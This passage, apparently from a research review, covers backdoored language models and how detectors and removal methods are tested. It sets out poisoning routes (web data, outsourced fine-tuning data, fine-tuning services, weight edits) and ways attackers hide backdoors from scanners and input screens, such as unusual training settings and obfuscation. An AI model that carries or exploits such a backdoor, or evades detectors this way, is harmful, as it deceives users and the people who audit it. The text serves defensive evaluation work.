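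Wei and colleagues describe a possible attack in which a company downloads a backdoored model to answer customer emails. The attacker sends an email in the style that triggers the backdoor, and the model adds a link to its draft reply, which an employee may pass on to other customers. The trigger doesn't need to occur naturally, because the person who planted the backdoor also supplies it.

Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset, and far more than 250 documents. However, both Souly's and Hu's experiments assume that the poisoned documents reach the training data, and a developer may filter them out first. Long passages of gibberish should be easy to remove, but the most effective poison in Hu's study was ordinary technical prose.

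If 90 examples are enough to plant a backdoor, one contractor who writes training data could produce them in a few days. Souly and colleagues note that companies often buy fine-tuning data from outside suppliers, but that researchers have studied the practicality of poisoning this data less than that of poisoning web data. An employee could instead alter the weights directly, and the benchmarks do not test the access controls needed to prevent this.

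Attackers can also plant a backdoor through a commercial fine-tuning service. AutoBackdoor uploaded poisoned data to OpenAI's service, and 100 examples gave an ASR of 98% on GPT-4o mini. Fine-tuning changes only the customer's copy of the model, so the danger is to people who use a product built on that copy.

These experiments and feasibility estimates show what an attacker could do but not how often anyone has done it. The 2023 Wikipedia figure, for example, estimates what someone could change and does not describe a real attack on a model. Even a good register of real incidents would probably miss many cases, because a well-made backdoor has no visible effect until someone uses the trigger. Hu's poisoned models passed the same ability tests as the clean ones, so a company that ran only those tests would have found nothing to report.

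## How backdoor detectors and removal methods are tested

Standard capability tests miss a well-made backdoor, so a company that downloads a model needs another way to check it. Researchers build detectors for different jobs, and test results for one job give little information about performance on the others.

| What the detector looks for | What the defender needs | One test case |
|---|---|---|
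| A poisoned training example | The training data | One example |
| A poisoned model | The model | One whole model |
| A triggered input | The running model and usually some trusted inputs | One input |

If the bookshop had downloaded its assistant from a public site, it would have no training data to search. It could scan the model before using it, or screen each customer's question as it arrives. A screen that stops every question containing "umbrella" would protect the shop, but the shop wouldn't know the trigger until a customer used it.

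### A sealed collection of models

The largest tests of model scanners come from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the programme's rounds. For most rounds, the organisers trained a new collection of models, about half of them with backdoors, and split it into three parts. They published the first part so that teams could develop their detectors. NIST kept the second part on its computers and ran each team's program on those models without internet access. The organisers held back the third part to check whether teams had tuned their programs to the second by submitting repeatedly.

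The teams never saw the sealed models, so they could not examine them by hand, and the result measured an automatic scanner.

Each program estimated the probability that a model was poisoned. The organisers first scored these estimates with cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. The penalty is 6.9 points for giving a clean model a 99.9% chance of being poisoned and 2.3 points for giving it a 90% chance, although either estimate would lead a buyer to reject a good model. Teams responded by adjusting their programs' confidence. In one round, the version with the best cross-entropy gave only two answers, 0 and 0.92. Another version from the same team was better at distinguishing poisoned models from clean ones but had a worse score.

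The organisers later made AUC the main measure. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen poisoned model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

Some detectors did much better on the published models than on the sealed ones. In the image round the organisers examined most closely, scores on the second and third parts were similar, so repeated submission doesn't seem to have given teams an unfair advantage. Detectors built for one image round often did badly on models from another, though one team's detectors improved on models from other rounds as the programme went on.

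### Perfect scores on 12 language models

TrojAI's first round on large language models, in April 2024, had 12 sealed models. The best programs from four teams reached an AUC of 1.

One of them, BAIT, relies on a side effect of training. A model that has learned to produce a fixed sentence after a trigger will often finish that sentence when given its first word, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore places each word or word piece in the model's vocabulary after many ordinary prompts, and looks for one that the model continues in the same way with near certainty. This recovers the attacker's sentence without finding the trigger. BAIT's developers also tested it on 110 open models they had fine-tuned themselves and three closed ones. Over all 125 models, its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for the search methods they had adapted for comparison.

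A perfect score on 12 models is unlikely to be luck. If six were poisoned, random scores would separate the poisoned models from the clean ones once in 924 tries. But catching all six is compatible with a true detection rate of only 61%.

The backdoors were also easy to find. The organisers noticed that a poisoned model would complete a trigger phrase when given only its first word, because the phrase appeared so often in the training data. For the next round, they planted subtler behaviour, such as answering the question correctly and then advertising an invented product, with wording that varied from answer to answer. BAIT depends on a fixed sentence, so its perfect score is weak evidence that it would find a backdoor like this.

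The April round also left out weak backdoors by requiring poisoned models to respond to each of their triggers more than 95% of the time. Researchers later ran the four programs with perfect scores on 12 models that had fallen short of this threshold. The results varied widely, and in the worst case AUC fell to about the level of guessing. A weak backdoor may be enough for an attacker if the trigger comes up often, like the file path in the experiment by Hu and colleagues.

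However, weak backdoors aren't always harder to find. In an earlier round on question-answering models, the same kind of check lowered the typical program's AUC by less than 0.05.

### Backdoors trained outside the usual range

Evaluators usually choose training settings that plant a backdoor efficiently, but an attacker can choose settings that hide it. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) tested what difference this makes, using RoBERTa-base, a small text classifier, with two datasets and three kinds of trigger.

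| Training | Poisoned share | Learning rate | When training stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | When the ASR reached 70% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes through the data |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | When the ASR reached 70% |

One study tested three detectors. Two search for a trigger by gradually changing a candidate text to make the model err more often. The third is a classifier trained on the weights of clean and poisoned models. On a hate speech dataset, changing the training intensity reduced the share of poisoned models the classifier caught from 100% to zero.

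Both unusual kinds of training made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. In some of the other six, detection rates may already have been too low to fall much further, because one detector found almost none of the film-review backdoors even after moderate training.

The reasons differ between aggressive and conservative training. Aggressive training makes the model respond to the exact trigger and hardly at all to similar text, so near matches don't guide a gradual search toward the trigger. It also moves the weights far from those in the third detector's examples, which all came from normal settings. After conservative training, near matches do guide the search, but the true trigger has a weaker effect, so the detector may not flag it even when the search reaches it.

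The main results count only poisoned models, so they don't show how many false alarms each detector would raise. RoBERTa-base is also very small by current standards. But TrojAI's much larger collection supports the general finding. Reese and colleagues report that many detectors still worked well when the architecture or source data changed, but were extremely sensitive to the learning rate, training length and kind of trigger. A detector's score therefore depends partly on the settings the organisers used.

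### Screening inputs for triggers

Many input screens check for unusual activity inside the model as it reads. An attacker who expects this can train the model to keep its activity on triggered inputs close to normal, which researchers call obfuscation.

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small random changes to the model's weights instead of looking at this activity. They record how each change affects the model's error on a set of trusted inputs and on the input under test. If the errors rise and fall together, the model is probably handling the new input in the same way as the trusted ones. If they don't, the method flags the input.

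The table gives the AUC for distinguishing triggered inputs from normal ones on fine-tuned language models. The baseline is the best of four screening methods that use the models' internal activity.

| Backdoor | Best activity-based screen | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed marker in the prompt | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Fact that the model must infer from a user's biography | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Obfuscated backdoor | 0.91 | 1.00 |

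The obfuscated model is a fair test of the four older detectors because it was trained to defeat detectors of that kind. It is closer to a static attack on the new method. An adaptive attacker would train the backdoor so that errors on triggered inputs rise and fall with errors on trusted inputs, and the new method's perfect score does not show how well it would perform against such a backdoor.

The method also needs much more computation than the screens it beats, many of which run the model only once per input. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest first running a screen that needs little computation, then using their method to check whatever the screen flags. This would reduce computation, but their method would never check an obfuscated input that passed the first screen.

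The way evaluators plant a backdoor also affects test results. TrojAI researchers used the known triggers to train simple probes on the internal activity of 40 poisoned language models. The probes reached an average AUC of 0.998 when the models' training data had placed the attacker's sentence directly after the trigger, but only 0.865 when the sentence could come anywhere later in the text.

### When hardly any models are poisoned

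About half the models in TrojAI were poisoned, but the share among models that people download is probably far lower. This changes what an alarm means. If b is the share of models that are poisoned, the share of alarms that are correct is

TPR × b / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b))

Suppose a scanner catches 95% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If half the models it scans are poisoned, 95% of its alarms are correct. If a website scans 100,000 models and only one in 1,000 is poisoned, the scanner catches 95 of the 100 poisoned models but also flags 4,995 clean ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct.

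For half the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be below 0.1%, or about one clean model in 1,050. Showing this with 95% confidence would require testing around 3,150 clean models with no false alarms. TrojAI's second language-model round had 136 sealed models. If half were clean, even zero false alarms would rule out only false positive rates above 4.3%.

The figure of one in 1,000 is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real share of poisoned models. False alarms are a bigger problem for input screens, which check far more cases than scanners do. If a screen flags 5% of normal inputs, a service that receives a million harmless messages a day would get 50,000 false alarms daily.

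Running a second scanner on the 5,090 flagged models can help. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 27% of the models flagged by both would have backdoors. But the mistakes may not be independent. Reese and colleagues found that clean models often learn shortcuts by accident, such as linking cows with grass, and that some inputs exploit these shortcuts much as a trigger exploits a backdoor. Both scanners could easily flag the same harmless model because of such a shortcut.

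When a scanner recovers a trigger, people can add it to ordinary inputs and see what the model does, whereas a scanner that only looks for odd patterns in the weights gives them just a number. But people can't always understand a recovered trigger. In a 2024 competition, entrants examined an image classifier with 16 planted backdoors, four of them secret, and reconstructed the triggers as pictures. A hundred people then tried to identify each picture from eight options. For the entry from TrojAI researchers, which came second on average, 92% recognised a clownfish but only 3% recognised an apple, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing.

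That competition resembles an audit, in which the examiner has to work out what is wrong with a model. But everyone knew this model was poisoned, so the result can't be used to estimate how often an auditor would wrongly report a problem in a clean model.

### Testing removal

A company that suspects a backdoor may prefer to repair the model. In TrojAI's removal rounds, each team's program received clean and poisoned models without labels and returned altered versions. The organisers, who knew the triggers, then compared each model before and after. They combined two aims in a score called fidelity:

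fidelity = [(ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before] × (ability after / ability before)

For a clean model, the first factor is 1, so the fidelity depends only on how much ability the model keeps. Suppose a repair lowers the success rate of the bookshop's umbrella trigger from 90% to 18% and the assistant's score on a general test from 60% to 54%. The fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72.

The language-model round had 21 sealed models and used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to measure ability. The best fidelity in the standings from late 2024 was 0.52. The published averages imply that nine of the models were clean, so a program that changed nothing would have scored 9/21, or 0.43, only 0.09 lower. After the leading program's repairs, triggers still worked 66% of the time on the poisoned models. Another program reduced this to about 41%, but its models scored 25% on MMLU, the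 score expected from guessing on four-option questions.

Removal has worked better on smaller models. One team reconstructed triggers in text classifiers and used them to remove the backdoors, which lowered the attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%. But Li and colleagues' AutoBackdoor attacks on language models mostly survived methods such as further training and pruning (deleting parts of the network).

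A model may still have a backdoor after a large fall in the ASR, because the ASR covers only the trigger that the evaluators tested. Some TrojAI image models had as many as four triggers. If the bookshop's assistant also had a hidden response to "lighthouse", a repair aimed at "umbrella" could reduce the measured ASR to zero without removing that response. The repaired assistant might also still respond to a similar word, such as "parasol". Even for "umbrella" itself, if 100 questions produced no biased recommendation, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, which is enough for an attacker who can try many times.

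Outside a benchmark, a model's owner usually doesn't know any of the triggers. Reese and colleagues conclude that no current method can guarantee complete removal. Detection also seems unlikely to provide a general guarantee, since Yan and colleagues cite proofs that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that is infeasible to detect.

### What 183 papers tested

TrojAI's sealed tests are unusual because most developers test their own defences. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. About 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of tiny pictures that are easy for modern classifiers to label. Only about 5% of the papers reported how long the defence takes to run.

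Abad and colleagues found that 58% of the papers they counted considered an attacker who knows the defence, though they also write that researchers almost never test against one. The count doesn't measure how hard researchers tried to break their own defences.

The team then ran more than 3,000 experiments covering about 15 defences, five attacks and three image datasets. Defences that worked on simple pictures often failed on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. Some left the backdoor in place, and others removed it but ruined the classifier's accuracy. Only one defence, Metasift, kept the attack success rate low and the accuracy high on ImageNet. The team used each defence's default settings, so careful tuning might have made some of the others work.

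In ten repeats of one experiment, the attack success rate (ASR) after treatment varied a lot for more than half the defences, so a single run can make a defence look much better or worse than it usually is. Several defences also reduced the accuracy of models that had no backdoor. If very few models are poisoned, that loss of accuracy is the effect most users would notice.

All these experiments were on image classifiers, so they don't show which defence is best for a language model. Many of the methods look for altered pixels or assume a short list of possible labels, and neither approach transfers easily to free text. But developers of text defences can still follow the advice on testing by repeating their runs, reporting the running time, applying the defence to some clean models and including a harder dataset than the one they used for tuning.

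### The cost of a poisoned model collection

Following that advice takes a lot of computing. The successful image experiments alone used more than 170 days of computing time, about an hour and a half each, on networks far smaller than a modern language model.

Backdoor scanners are hard to test mainly because each test case is a whole model. A scanner benchmark with 500 cases needs 500 models, whereas a jailbreak benchmark can send 500 requests to one model. If two scanners are tested on separate sets of models, distinguishing a 90% detection rate from an 80% one takes about 200 poisoned models per scanner, by the formula for two separate samples. Testing both scanners on the same models would reduce that number.

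TrojAI made 19,264 models. Only 194 were large language models, but these took up a quarter of the storage. A 2021 round on small text classifiers had 2,664 models totalling 35 gigabytes, while the first language-model round had 24 models, including the published ones, totalling 305 gigabytes. The organisers trained 209 models to get those 24.

To save computing, they fine-tuned existing language models instead of training every model from scratch, as they had for many earlier rounds. Fine-tuned copies of one model have similar weights, so a scanner can detect backdoors more easily by comparing a suspect model with the original and looking for odd changes. This comparison is realistic when an attacker alters a public model and uploads it again, but not when the original training data was poisoned, because the buyer then has no clean original to compare.

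Automation makes fine-tuned test models cheap to produce. At AutoBackdoor's rate of 32 cents and 21 minutes per model, 200 poisoned models would cost about $64 and take 70 hours on one machine. Scanning a model for backdoors can take longer than making it. In a TrojAI round on models that locate objects in images, existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours per model, 300 times the time limit. The TrojAI team that reported this reduced its own scanner's time to a few hundred seconds.

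Testing a scanner on two hundred models made with one recipe would cover only one kind of backdoor. Evaluators would have to make more sets with different training settings, triggers and hidden behaviours to cover the variation that made the detectors fail in Yan's study. They would also need clean models trained with the same range of settings to measure false alarms.
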